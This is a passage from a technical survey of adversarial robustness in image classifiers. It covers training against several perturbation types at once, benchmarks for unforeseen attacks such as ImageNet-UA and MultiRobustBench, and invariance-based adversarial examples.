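The L∞ budget on CIFAR-10 was 4/255, half the usual size. A CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ noise alone was 8.7% accurate when the attacker could choose either L∞ noise or rotations and shifts, so training on both attacks recovered most of the lost accuracy. The networks trained on several attacks were 100% accurate on their training images, which suggests that the remaining difficulty is generalising to new images.

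The result was much worse when Tramèr and Boneh combined L∞, L2 and L1 noise on MNIST, with budgets of 0.3, 2 and 10 respectively. Separate networks resisted each kind of noise well, but a single network reached only about 50% accuracy against the union of all three.

The cause was partly *gradient masking*, in which a network looks robust because its gradients give the attack no useful direction. To resist L∞ noise, the network learned to ignore brightness below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an L∞ attack cannot raise them above that threshold. An L2 attack with a budget of 2 can turn four black pixels fully white, but PGD doesn't find this change, because the gradient at a black pixel is zero until its value passes the threshold. The network therefore seemed to resist L1 and L2 noise during training, but attacks that need no gradients showed that it was vulnerable.

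### Attacks that mix two kinds of change

Union robustness assumes that the attacker uses one type of change per picture. Tramèr and Boneh also tested attackers who split their budget between two types, with a share β for one and 1 − β for the other. With β = 0.5, for example, the attacker can rotate the picture by up to 15° instead of 30°, shift it by up to 1.5 pixels instead of 3, and add noise up to half the L∞ budget.

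For a linear classifier, mixing two kinds of Lp noise does no more harm than using the stronger kind alone, because the largest drop that noise can cause in the correct class's score is proportional to its budget. If the full L∞ budget can lower the score by 3 and the full L1 budget by 4, half of each lowers it by at most 1.5 + 2 = 3.5, which is less than L1 noise alone. A rotation's effect need not shrink in proportion to its angle, so an attacker can use a smaller rotation, keep most of its effect, and use the remaining budget for noise. Tramèr and Boneh proved in their simplified data model that mixing noise with spatial changes is strictly stronger than either alone against a class of linear classifiers.

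Neural networks behaved similarly:

| Data and attacks | Accuracy, one type per picture | Accuracy, mixed attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ with rotations and shifts | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ with rotations and shifts | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ with L1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Zhang and Wang address a similar problem by training on combined warps and noise, but their attacker can use the full budget for each change. A classifier with high union accuracy may still be vulnerable to either kind of combined attack.

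### Choosing the worst direction at each step

Worst-loss training runs a separate attack for each norm and compares only the finished pictures. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, compare the norms at every step instead. From the current change δₜ, their *multi steepest descent* (MSD) computes three candidates:

δ_p = Π_p(δₜ + v_p), for p = 1, 2 and ∞

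δₜ₊₁ = the candidate with the highest L(θ, x + δ_p, y)

Here v_p is the step for each norm, and Π_p projects the result onto that norm's ball. The L∞ step moves every value by the same amount, the L2 step follows the gradient, and the L1 step changes only the values with the largest gradients. The attack can switch norms from one step to the next, but the final perturbation always lies inside at least one of the three balls.

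Maini and colleagues reached 58.4% union accuracy on MNIST with MSD, at the budgets Tramèr and Boneh had used, compared with 42.1% for worst-loss training. The MSD network had fewer threshold filters. MSD was also less sensitive to the training settings. About 40% of MSD runs exceeded 50% accuracy, while only 10% of worst-loss runs exceeded 40%. On CIFAR-10, MSD reached 47.0%, average-loss training 40.6% and worst-loss training 34.9%.

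### Two norms instead of three

Training with three attacks takes about three times as long as ordinary adversarial training, and training with MSD takes about twice as long. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, train on L1 or L∞ noise in each batch and leave out L2. Their method, E-AT, takes about as long as training on one norm.

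The reason for leaving out L2 is geometric. If neither of two changes fools a linear classifier, no weighted average of them does either. A linear classifier that is robust in the L1 and L∞ balls is therefore robust to every weighted average of changes from the two. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 for L1 and 8/255 for L∞, these averages include an L2 ball of radius about 0.62, larger than the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Without the averages, the two balls cover an L2 ball of radius only 0.22. Neural networks aren't linear, but when Croce and Hein varied the two budgets and kept their product constant, L2 robustness hardly changed, as the linear theory predicts.

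E-AT chooses the norm with the higher error more often:

probability of p = error_p / (error₁ + error_∞)

If a network gets 80% of pictures wrong under L1 noise and 40% under L∞ noise, two thirds of the training batches use L1 noise. With this weighting, E-AT can quickly repair an existing network. Three passes through the training pictures (*epochs*) raised the union accuracy of an L∞-trained ResNet-18 from 7.7% to 42.2%, while its L∞ accuracy fell only from 48.1% to 44.3%. Training a network from scratch with E-AT gave almost the same union accuracy.

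### Keeping the L∞ robustness that a network already has

RAMP, by Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, adds a penalty to worst-loss training. It applies to pictures that the network labels correctly under L∞ noise. For each one, it measures how much the network's class probabilities under L1 noise differ from those under L∞ noise:

L = L_worst + λ · L_KL

L_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty is meant to stop the network from losing L∞ robustness as it learns to resist L1 noise. When training from scratch, RAMP also uses part of the update from ordinary training in each layer where that update points in roughly the same direction as the adversarial one.

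The table compares PreAct ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. Croce and Hein measured all the results except RAMP's, which comes from Jiang and Singh. "Random norm" means each batch uses one of the three norms, chosen at random.

| Training | Union | Average of three | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
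| L∞ only | 6.3% | 38.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 84.0% |
| L2 only | 20.9% | 40.5% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 88.9% |
| L1 only | 22.1% | 48.8% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 85.9% |
| Average loss | 40.1% | 53.8% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 84.6% |
| Random norm | 40.4% | 54.2% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 83.9% |
| E-AT | 42.4% | 54.2% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| MSD | 43.9% | 53.4% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 81.1% |
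| Worst loss | 44.0% | 53.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 80.4% |
| RAMP | 44.6% | 53.4% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 81.2% |

Training on several norms matters much more than which method is used to do it. RAMP beats worst-loss training by 0.6 points, about as much as results vary between runs, and MSD's earlier advantage over worst-loss training has disappeared. Ranking methods by average accuracy is also misleading, because E-AT and random-norm training have the highest averages but not the highest union accuracy.

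The trade-off is also much milder than in the theorem. The network trained only on L∞ noise reached 48.1% accuracy under that noise, which is a natural upper limit for accuracy on the union. RAMP reached 44.6% on the union, only 3.5 points lower. L1 accuracy fell further, from 59.5% in the network specialised for L1 to 48.3% in RAMP.

Larger networks do better. Jiang and Singh used RAMP to fine-tune a WideResNet-70-16, which is much larger and was trained with extra data, and reached 53.3% on the union, compared with 51.6% for E-AT. Their ImageNet results are harder to judge because their score for E-AT is lower than one measured earlier. For a ResNet-50 with budgets of 4/255, 2 and 255, they report 20.9% for RAMP and 17.8% for E-AT, but Croce and Hein had measured 21.7% for E-AT on the same starting network. Differences in testing or fine-tuning can be as large as the difference between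 the methods.

The best method also depends on the budgets. Jiang and Singh raised the L2 budget on CIFAR-10 to 1.5, well beyond the 0.62 that E-AT's geometry covers. E-AT fell to 25.5%, while worst-loss training reached 35.6% and RAMP reached 37.1%.

*S2O* (2026) adds to RAMP a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights and reports the best union accuracy at two sets of budgets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several expert networks and decides for each picture how to use them. It reached 18.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.2% for MSD, and 39.7% on ImageNet-100, compared with 35.8%.

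Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, kept L∞ training and added random noise to the network's input. Training adjusts the strength of the noise for each pixel value, and the network averages its answers over many noisy copies. They reason that L∞ training flattens the boundary between classes, so harmful L∞, L2 and L1 changes point in more similar directions. The noise raised union accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 14 to 20 points for four L∞ training methods and lengthened training by about 10%.

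### Certified training for several norms

*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) adapts the approaches above to certified defences. Its framework, CURE, uses *interval bound propagation*, which calculates lower and upper bounds on the values in each part of the network when the input varies within a given range. The correct label is guaranteed throughout that range if the lower bound on its score is higher than the upper bound on every other label's score.

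CURE attacks a picture and then calculates bounds for a small box around the result, which makes the bounds tight enough for training. It does this for L∞ and L2 and combines the two losses by adding them, taking the larger one or using half of each batch for each norm. A fuller version also trains the network to have similar bounds for the two norms, much as RAMP does with predictions. A more precise verifier then checks the trained network.

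The table gives certified accuracy under L∞, L2 and L1 together. CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks had seven layers.

| Data | Budgets (L∞, L2, L1) | L∞ training only | Best CURE version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3, 1, 2 | 38.5% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, 0.5, 1 | 3.5% | 29.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255, 36/255, 72/255 | 12.9% | 23.5% |

CURE's abstract gives its union robustness as 32.0%, 25.8% and 10.6%, but these figures are the gains in percentage points. The CIFAR-10 network labelled only 40.2% of unaltered pictures correctly. The L1 budget in that test was a twelfth of the usual one, so the 29.3% is not comparable with the results in the table of uncertified methods.

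### How far do L∞-trained networks fall?

Croce and Hein tested five public CIFAR-10 networks trained against L∞ noise. Their accuracy under that noise was 51% to 66%, but their union accuracy was 5% to 11%. The network that was most accurate under L∞ noise fell from 65.6% to 8.1%. On ImageNet, four L∞-trained networks had 30% to 42% accuracy under L∞ noise and 0% to 3% union accuracy.

Nearly all of this fall comes from L1 noise. An L1 budget of 12 lets an attacker switch twelve pixel values from black to full brightness, while L∞ training only prepares a network for changes of about 0.03 to each value. The measured accuracy also depends on the strength of the L1 attack. Maini and colleagues measured 15.6% union accuracy for their L∞-trained ResNet-18, and Patil and colleagues measured about 15% to 20% for theirs. Croce and Hein used a newer L1 attack and measured 6.3% for a similar network,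 so older union results are probably too high.

*Auto-ART* (2026) reports that ten networks from RobustBench lost an average of 12.3 points when their accuracy was averaged over several norms, and 23.5 points under the worst norm. These losses are much smaller than the 46 to 58 points lost by the networks that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10. Smaller L1 budgets or weaker attacks could explain the difference, so the *Auto-ART* figures are evidence that accuracy falls, but not reliable evidence of how much. *Auto-ART* also found that L∞-trained networks were weakest against L1 perturbations.

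In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue that a single budget for each norm is not enough either. Their attacks search for the smallest change to each picture that fools the network, which gives the network's accuracy at every budget at once. They tested 30 robust networks under L0, L1, L2 and L∞ noise. Only one of the networks, from Maini and colleagues, had been trained on several norms. Rankings often changed with the budget. Under L2 noise, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. A union result similarly holds only for the set of budgets used.

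Their attacks were also slightly better at finding small L1 changes than AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks that RobustBench uses, on 12 of the 13 held-out networks, and equally good on the other. Even recent L1 accuracies may therefore be a little too high.

### Beyond Lp norms

Most work on union robustness covers only L∞, L2 and L1. The main exceptions include Tramèr and Boneh's work on rotations and shifts, and the tests of perceptual adversarial training, which combined Lp noise with stAdv and ReColorAdv.

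Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used many more attacks, 21 in total, in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*. Three use Lp noise, one is perceptual PGD, and the other 17 include fog, snow, blur, elastic warps and colour shifts. They first fine-tuned an L∞-trained network on one attack at a time. Training on Lp noise improved robustness to most of the other attacks, but training on most of the others reduced robustness to Lp noise.

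Running all 21 attacks at every step is slow, so their method, CAS, picks one at a time. It treats the choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, like a gambler deciding which of several slot machines to play. Each attack v gets a score:

score_v = exp(α · R_v) + √(2 · log ΣN / N_v)

R_v is higher if recent training on attack v lowered the loss under that attack and under the others. N_v is the number of times CAS has chosen attack v, and ΣN is the total for all attacks. The second term raises the scores of rarely used attacks so that they can be chosen again. CAS then picks at random, with higher-scoring attacks more likely to be picked.

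On CIFAR-10, CAS raised the weighted average of robust accuracy from 33.5% to 51.8%. Choosing attacks at random reached 51.4%, so most of the gain came from training on many attacks rather than from the bandit rule. PCGrad, which runs every attack and adjusts conflicting gradients, reached 52.1% but took about 20 times as long.

Wang and colleagues do not report union accuracy, which could be far lower than these averages. When Croce and Hein tested an E-AT network on eight unseen attacks, its average accuracy was 40.4% and its union accuracy was 15.9%. The weighting in CAS also affects the average, because the three Lp attacks count for half of it and the other 18 attacks for the rest.

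## Do defences hold against attacks they were not built for?

Training on a list of attacks may not help against an attacker who uses something that isn't on it. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed the strictest test of this, a contest between attackers and defenders. A classifier decides whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle, or abstains. Attackers can submit any picture. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) suggests photographs, 3D renderings, composites and the output of generative models. Several people then label the picture. The defence loses if they all agree that it clearly shows one of the two objects and the classifier chooses the other. Ambiguous pictures, such as a bird riding a bicycle, don't count.

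The rules allow a classifier to abstain on every attack, but it must label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary bird and bicycle pictures and make no mistakes on the ones it labels.

Attackers receive the code and the trained network, so they can search for mistakes in private. A classifier that confidently mislabels one realistic bird picture in 100,000 would look almost perfect on an ordinary accuracy test, but an attacker who generated a million bird pictures needs only one success and could expect about ten. The main prize was for the first defence to survive 90 days.

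### The warm-up and the missing contest

The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks: 1,000 pictures with L∞ noise, 1,000 rotated and shifted by grid search, and 100 with L2 noise. The leaderboard on the project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, includes these results:

| Classifier | Date | Rotations and shifts | L∞ noise | L2 noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
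| Ordinary ResNet | September 2018 | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2 | January 2019 | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After the last entry, by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, the organisers announced on the page that they were checking the result and preparing the full contest. The full contest probably never took place. The announcement is still on the page, there is no known record of a prize or a broken defence, and the contest's code, Open Philanthropy's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, is listed as last changed on 17 September 2020.

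The perfect score shows that one classifier can resist small noise, rotations and shifts together, at least when it only has to separate two very different classes. It is much weaker evidence that the classifier would resist other attacks. None of the three attacks bends, recolours or generates a picture, and defenders knew all three in advance. Brown and colleagues expected many entries to resist those attacks but not others.

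Even for the three known attacks, the score leaves some doubt. The percentages are accuracies at 80% coverage, which normally means that the 20% of pictures on which a classifier is least confident are excluded. If 80 of the 100 pictures with L2 noise counted, a classifier with a perfect score could still have a true error rate of nearly 4%, and a single error would have been enough to lose the contest.

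### ImageNet-UA

A benchmark can measure partial success, which the contest's rule cannot. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, introduced ImageNet-UA, a set of six attacks that defenders agree not to use in training. One adds L1 noise and one, called Elastic, is a smoothed version of stAdv. The other four were new:

- JPEG changes the frequency components that JPEG compression stores.
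- Fog covers the picture with an adjustable pattern of mist.
- Snow adds flakes and adjusts their brightness and direction.
- Gabor adds patches of striped noise.

The strength of an attack can affect whether a defence appears to work. One network trained against L2 noise seemed to resist Elastic when the warps were small, but failed when they were larger. Kang and colleagues therefore tested each attack at six strengths. The range runs from where a network trained on the attack does almost as well as on unaltered pictures to where its accuracy falls below 25% or the pictures start to confuse people. Within this range, they chose the six strengths at which networks trained on the attack had accuracies closest to those for L∞ noise, so that no attack would be much harder than the others.

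The score for an attack A compares the tested network with the specialists:

UAR(A) = 100 × Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ) / Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ)

Acc is the tested network's accuracy at strength εₖ, and ATA is the best accuracy that training on A itself achieved. If a network's six accuracies add up to 210 and the specialists' add up to 420, the score is 50. The overall score is the average over the six attacks. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100:

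| Training | Unaltered accuracy | L∞ score | Average score, six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87% | 7 | 14 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 84% | 72 | 42 |
| L∞, 16/255 | 75% | 89 | 38 |
| L∞, 32/255 | 71% | 88 | 32 |
| L2, 2400/255 | 77% | 80 | 51 |
| L∞, 8/255, and L2, 2400/255 | 77% | 80 | 51 |

Training against L∞ noise helps against unseen attacks up to a point. When the training noise exceeds 8/255, the network continues to improve on L∞ noise but gets worse on the six other attacks, so a researcher who measured only L∞ robustness would choose the wrong network. L2 training generalises better, and adding L∞ noise to it doubles the computation for almost no gain. Networks trained against the attack they are tested on score above 80, and often above 90, which is far higher than even the best general defence.

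### The expanded version

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues enlarged the benchmark to nineteen attacks in a new version of the same paper, which also appeared as *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (2023). Eight attacks count towards the score: JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor, which remain from the earlier version, and four new ones. Wood overlays wood-like rings, Kaleidoscope overlays coloured polygons, Pixel makes parts of the picture coarser, and Glitch greys the picture out and shifts its colour channels in horizontal bands. Each attack has adjustable controls, such as the brightness of each snowflake, and uses PGD to find the most harmful settings within a limit.

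The new score, UA2, is the average accuracy under the eight attacks at medium strength. To check that the pictures still matched their labels, Kaufmann and colleagues had four people label each one. The majority chose the correct label for 91.2% of attacked pictures and 95.4% of unaltered ones. The exception was the Glitch attack, where the majority was correct for 80.2% of pictures and another 16% were judged too corrupted or ambiguous to label.

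Optimising an attack's settings lowers accuracy far more than choosing them at random. With random settings, an ordinary ResNet-50 had 55% accuracy and an L2-trained one had 43%. With the worst settings PGD could find, accuracy fell to 1.6% for the ordinary network and 13.9% for the L2-trained one. A test with random snow or stripes would therefore have wrongly ranked the ordinary network as more robust.

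The table shows the average and three of the attacks:

| Network | Unaltered | UA2 | Elastic | JPEG | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76% | 1.6% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training | 55% | 10.0% | 12% | 7% | 1% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56% | 13.9% | 12% | 40% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | 86% | 17.7% | 43% | 0% | 24% |
| ViT-base, L∞ training | 77% | 25.8% | 26% | 53% | 8% |
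| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86% | 27.7% | 43% | 14% | 46% |

DINOv2 did best among the networks without adversarial training, having learned from a very large collection of unlabelled pictures. It resists warps and polygons better than the noise-trained transformer does, but it is much weaker against JPEG perturbations. The average hides these differences, and an attacker would choose the attack that works best against the network.

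### Does large-scale pretraining make a network robust?

Pretraining is attractive as a defence because it requires no assumptions about the attack. Kaufmann and colleagues found further support for it in ConvNeXt-V2, which adds self-supervised pretraining and a new normalisation layer to ConvNeXt. At the largest size they compared, UA2 rose from 10.6% to 19.1%, though the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. More data alone may help less. In the 2019 study, a network trained on about a billion images scored 19, compared with 13 for its ordinary counterpart. AugMix, which mixes simple random alterations of each training picture, raised a smaller network's score from 13 to 23.

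DINOv2's lead is also uncertain. Under PGD, its accuracy was 17%, 15% and 14% at L∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Quadrupling the budget should reduce accuracy much more, as it did for the L∞-trained ResNet-50, which fell from 47% to 24%. DINOv2's nearly constant accuracy suggests that PGD failed to find harmful changes. Two stronger attacks from AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0% at all three budgets. The eight attacks used to compute UA2 also rely on PGD, so DINOv2's UA2 score of 27.7% may be too high as well.

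DINOv2 is not immune to ordinary shifts either, as the camera-movement test by Shifman and Weiss showed.

### MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defences for CIFAR-10 against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. The nine are L1, L2 and L∞ noise, stAdv, Elastic, ReColorAdv, two JPEG attacks and attacks within an LPIPS limit. None of the defences was trained on all nine.

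Their *competitiveness ratio* resembles the ImageNet-UA score. It divides a defence's accuracy under an attack by the accuracy of a small network trained on that attack, and multiplies by 100. One leaderboard uses the average over all 180 combinations of attack and strength, and the other uses the lowest value.

Among the 16 defences, the highest average ratio was 67.8 and the highest worst-case ratio was 3.3. The ratio is a percentage of the specialist's accuracy, which can't exceed 100%, so a ratio of 3.3 means an accuracy of at most 3.3%. Random guessing among ten classes would give 10%, so every defence did worse than guessing under at least one attack.

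Networks trained with perceptual adversarial training, with and without an added penalty, had the two best worst-case results, but they were only about 72% accurate on unaltered pictures. Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to defend against overall. For two such attacks, Elastic and stAdv, the best average ratios were 38 and 50, and neither was achieved by a network in the top three of the average ranking.

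Extra training data raised the average. The top-scoring network was trained on L∞, L2 and L1 noise with extra data. Without that data, the same method scored 63.5, slightly below the 65.4 of a network trained only on L2 noise with a million synthetic images. In a separate experiment, adding synthetic images to perceptual training raised the average but left the worst case about the same. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case, because resistance to the Elastic attack declined.

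### A theory of when robustness carries over

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, examine when training against one set of changes should protect against a larger one. Let S(x) be the set of versions of picture x that the defender trains against, and T(x) the larger set that the attacker can use. L_S and L_T are the average losses under the worst change in each set. The defender can estimate L_S but needs L_T to be low.

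The theory splits the network into a part h, which turns the picture into a list of features, and a part g, which turns the features into class scores. The *variation* of h over a set N is the largest difference between the features of any two allowed versions of a picture, averaged over pictures:

V(h, N) = E max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂, with x₁ and x₂ in N(x)

The main result is

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

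Here σ limits how fast g's scores can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the scores. The unaltered picture belongs to both sets, and moving from it to any picture in T changes the features by no more than the variation. The scores therefore change by at most σ times the variation, and the loss by at most ρ times the change in the scores. If ρ = 1, σ = 2 and the variation is 0.1, the larger set can add at most 0.2 to the average loss.

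A defender who doesn't know T can't measure V(h, T). The theory therefore needs an *expansion function* s, which limits the unknown variation in terms of the known one:

V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S))

The function must approach zero as V(h, S) does, so that reducing the variation over S also reduces the limit on the variation over T. Such a function exists if h is linear and T is a ball of the same norm as S with twice the radius, because the variation over T is then exactly twice the variation over S. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal prove that a linear function also exists when S and T are balls of different norms, if h doesn't stretch some directions far more than others. If S contains only the unaltered picture, no such function exists in general, because the variation over S is zero for every network.

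Neural networks lie between these cases. A flexible network can be almost flat inside the L∞ ball and very steep just outside it. The researchers measured hundreds of saved versions of a ResNet-18 and found that the variation grew at a moderate, roughly predictable rate. But they compared only L∞ and L2 balls, so their result gives little reason to expect the same for rotations or new colours. They also warn that the bound can be too loose to predict the actual loss.

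### A penalty on variation

The theory suggests a simple addition to adversarial training. The network learns to lower the average of

max ℓ(f(x′), y) + λ · max ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂

where x′ and x″ range over S(x). The first term is the usual loss under attack. For the second, PGD adjusts two copies of the picture at once to push their features as far apart as possible, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

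The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column counts pictures classified correctly under the training noise, larger L∞ and L2 noise, stAdv and ReColorAdv:

| Training | Unaltered | Training noise | Training noise and stAdv | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 83% | 47% | 4% | 2% |
| L∞ with penalty | 73% | 49% | 19% | 13% |
| L2 | 88% | 67% | 1% | 0.3% |
| L2 with penalty | 85% | 67% | 34% | 12% |

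The penalty makes the network more resistant to warps it never trained on, without making it less resistant to the training noise. But it lowers the L∞-trained network's accuracy on unaltered pictures by ten points, and at least one attack still succeeds on about seven pictures in eight. The L∞-trained networks correctly classified every picture recoloured by ReColorAdv that they had also classified correctly under the noise.

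The penalty had mixed effects on perceptual adversarial training. With a training limit of 0.5, accuracy under L∞ noise, L2 noise, stAdv and ReColorAdv together rose from 2% to 25%. With a limit of 1, it rose only from 28% to 29%. Accuracy under LPA, the strongest perceptual attack, rose from 10% to 31%, but LPA was not really unforeseen, because perceptual training uses a faster version of it. On the ImageNet-100 version of the expanded benchmark, L2 training reached 25.0%, perceptual training 26.2%, and perceptual training with the penalty 29.5%.

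### Cleaning the picture with a diffusion model

*Diffusion purification* adds random noise to each incoming picture, uses a diffusion model to remove it, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier, all without training against any attack. The added noise is meant to drown out the attacker's changes, and the diffusion model is then meant to restore a natural picture.

The noising formula for diffusion models shows which changes diffusion purification should remove. With ᾱₜ = 0.64, each pixel value shrinks to 0.8 times its size and receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. A pixel change of 8/255 shrinks to about 0.025, far below the noise. An attack that changes the colour of a whole wall by 0.5 still leaves a change of 0.4. Averaged over a patch of 400 pixels, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.03, so the new colour remains obvious and the model should reproduce it.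 The same should hold for a rotated object or a well-made generated picture. Small warps are an intermediate case because they mainly alter values along edges.

Tests of simpler defences fit this reasoning. JPEG compression failed to remove any of the recolouring attacks that Yuan and colleagues tested. Blurring undid part of the damage from stAdv, but only until the attacker took the blur into account. In 2025, Collins and colleagues averaged a classifier's predictions over altered copies of each picture. This stopped most attacks that hide a faint pattern in a generated picture, but few of those that add visible features of the wrong class.

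Purification is hard to evaluate because it is random and runs the image through many denoising steps. MultiRobustBench excludes defences with random outputs because its white-box attacks might fail against them, which would make them look safer than they are. A fair test has to attack the purifier and the classifier together and average the results over many random runs.

### Detection and abstention

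A classifier can also refuse to answer when a picture looks suspicious. The simplest way to do this is with a confidence threshold, but that worked poorly in the warm-up, where the ordinary ResNet scored 1.6% under L∞ noise even at 80% coverage. It must have been confident in most of its wrong answers. Some defences therefore combine adversarial training with a rule for abstaining. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal cite two that train on L∞ noise and aim to handle stronger attacks, including larger Lp changes, though these are still very different from recolouring a picture or generating a new picture of a bird.

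A detector that has learned to recognise particular attacks has the same problem as a classifier trained on them. TaFD, a 2026 defence that predicts the attack type before classifying the image, had the highest accuracy under stAdv in its paper's comparison, but it had been trained on stAdv.

Generated pictures may be easier to detect, since they often contain traces of the generator. Under the bird-or-bicycle rules, a defence could abstain on all of them. But the rules also allow unmodified photographs, which contain no trace of an attack for a detector to find. Ordinary classifiers get some of these wrong, as the ImageNet-A collection shows.

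## What if the true label changes and the classifier does not notice?

A few strokes can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5. A classifier that still predicts 3 is wrong, but an ordinary robustness test would count the prediction as correct because it uses the original image's label. The altered image is an *invariance-based adversarial example*, because its true label changed and the classifier's prediction did not. Most attacks are designed to produce *sensitivity-based adversarial examples*, which change the prediction while keeping the true label the same.

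Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define both kinds for a picture x that the classifier f labels correctly and an altered picture x* at most ε away:

- Sensitivity-based: f(x*) ≠ f(x), on the assumption that o(x*) = o(x).
- Invariance-based: f(x*) = f(x), but o(x*) ≠ o(x).

Here o is the oracle label. In the second case, x* must still show a recognisable class, so a scribble doesn't count. The limit ε rules out the trivial attack of replacing an 8 with any digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8.

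The two kinds of adversarial example can end in the same image. On a map with all the 3s on the left and all the 5s on the right, the classifier's border might mostly follow the true one but bulge to the right in one place, so that the classifier labels a pocket of 5s as 3s. An attacker can reach an image in this pocket from a 5 just outside it, crossing only the classifier's border and changing its answer, or from a 3, crossing only the true border and changing the true label.

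### Finding out what a classifier ignores

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, introduced invariance-based examples, with no limit on their distance from the original picture. Ordinary networks discard information at many layers, so it is hard to see what they ignore. The researchers therefore built an invertible network F, which turns a picture into an equally long list of numbers and can turn the list back into the exact picture. The first numbers, z_s, are the class scores, and the rest, z_n, have no effect on the answer. With ten classes and a 784-pixel picture of a digit, z_n would contain 774 numbers.

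The attack combines the class scores of one picture with the ignored numbers, z̃_n, of another:

x* = F⁻¹(z_s, z̃_n)

On ImageNet, the resulting pictures looked like the second picture but had the same 1,000 class scores as the first. The invertible network's error rate on ordinary pictures was 29.5%, close to that of common networks such as VGG19 (28.7%). A gradient search produced similar pictures for ResNet-152, which is not invertible, so the problem is not specific to invertible networks. Jacobsen and colleagues relied on sample pictures as evidence of the resemblance and did not collect human labels.

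They blame cross-entropy, the standard training loss. Once a few features predict the training labels, the network gains little by using any others. In terms of mutual information I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, a picture x tells us about its class y in two parts:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

Cross-entropy training increases the first part but does not stop class information from remaining in z_n. On MNIST, a second classifier that used only z_n was more accurate than the original.

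Their alternative loss trains the two classifiers against each other:

min over θ, max over φ: −log p_θ(y | z_s) + log q_φ(y | z_n)

Here p_θ and q_φ are the probabilities that the main network and the second classifier give the correct class. The second classifier learns to predict the class from z_n, while the main network learns to leave no class information there. A further term encourages z_s and z_n to be independent. After this training, replacing z_n changed a digit's style but not its class.

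To test the effect on accuracy, Jacobsen and colleagues added a shortcut to MNIST. In one version, a single pixel on the edge of each training picture gave away the class; in the other, the background texture did. The test pictures had no such pixel, or had random textures. These were the error rates:

| Network and loss | Pixel removed | Textures randomised |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
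| Invertible, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible, alternative loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The paper reports an improvement of up to 38 points, but that figure comes from comparing an invertible network trained with the new loss to a different kind of network. On the same invertible network, the new loss gives a gain of 22 points with the pixel and 14 with the textures.

### When the norm ball reaches another class

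A classifier that labels every picture "3" is perfectly robust to noise but misses every change of class. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses this extreme case to show that stability alone is not enough. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to give the same label throughout each norm ball, which causes errors if the ball contains pictures of another class.

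Suppose a picture is a grey square, described by one brightness value from 0 to 1. People call it "dark" below 0.5 and "light" from 0.5 upwards. A test square at 0.3 is 0.2 away from the nearest light square.

- With a budget of 0.1, a robust classifier must answer "dark" from 0.2 to 0.4, which is correct.
- With a budget of 0.25, it must answer "dark" from 0.05 to 0.55, which is wrong from 0.5 upwards.

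A budget just below 0.2 avoids this error, but it still lets the classifier label a square at 0.05 "light", even though that square is darker than the original. Moving by 0.25 preserves the true label in one direction and changes it in the other, so no single budget prevents both errors.

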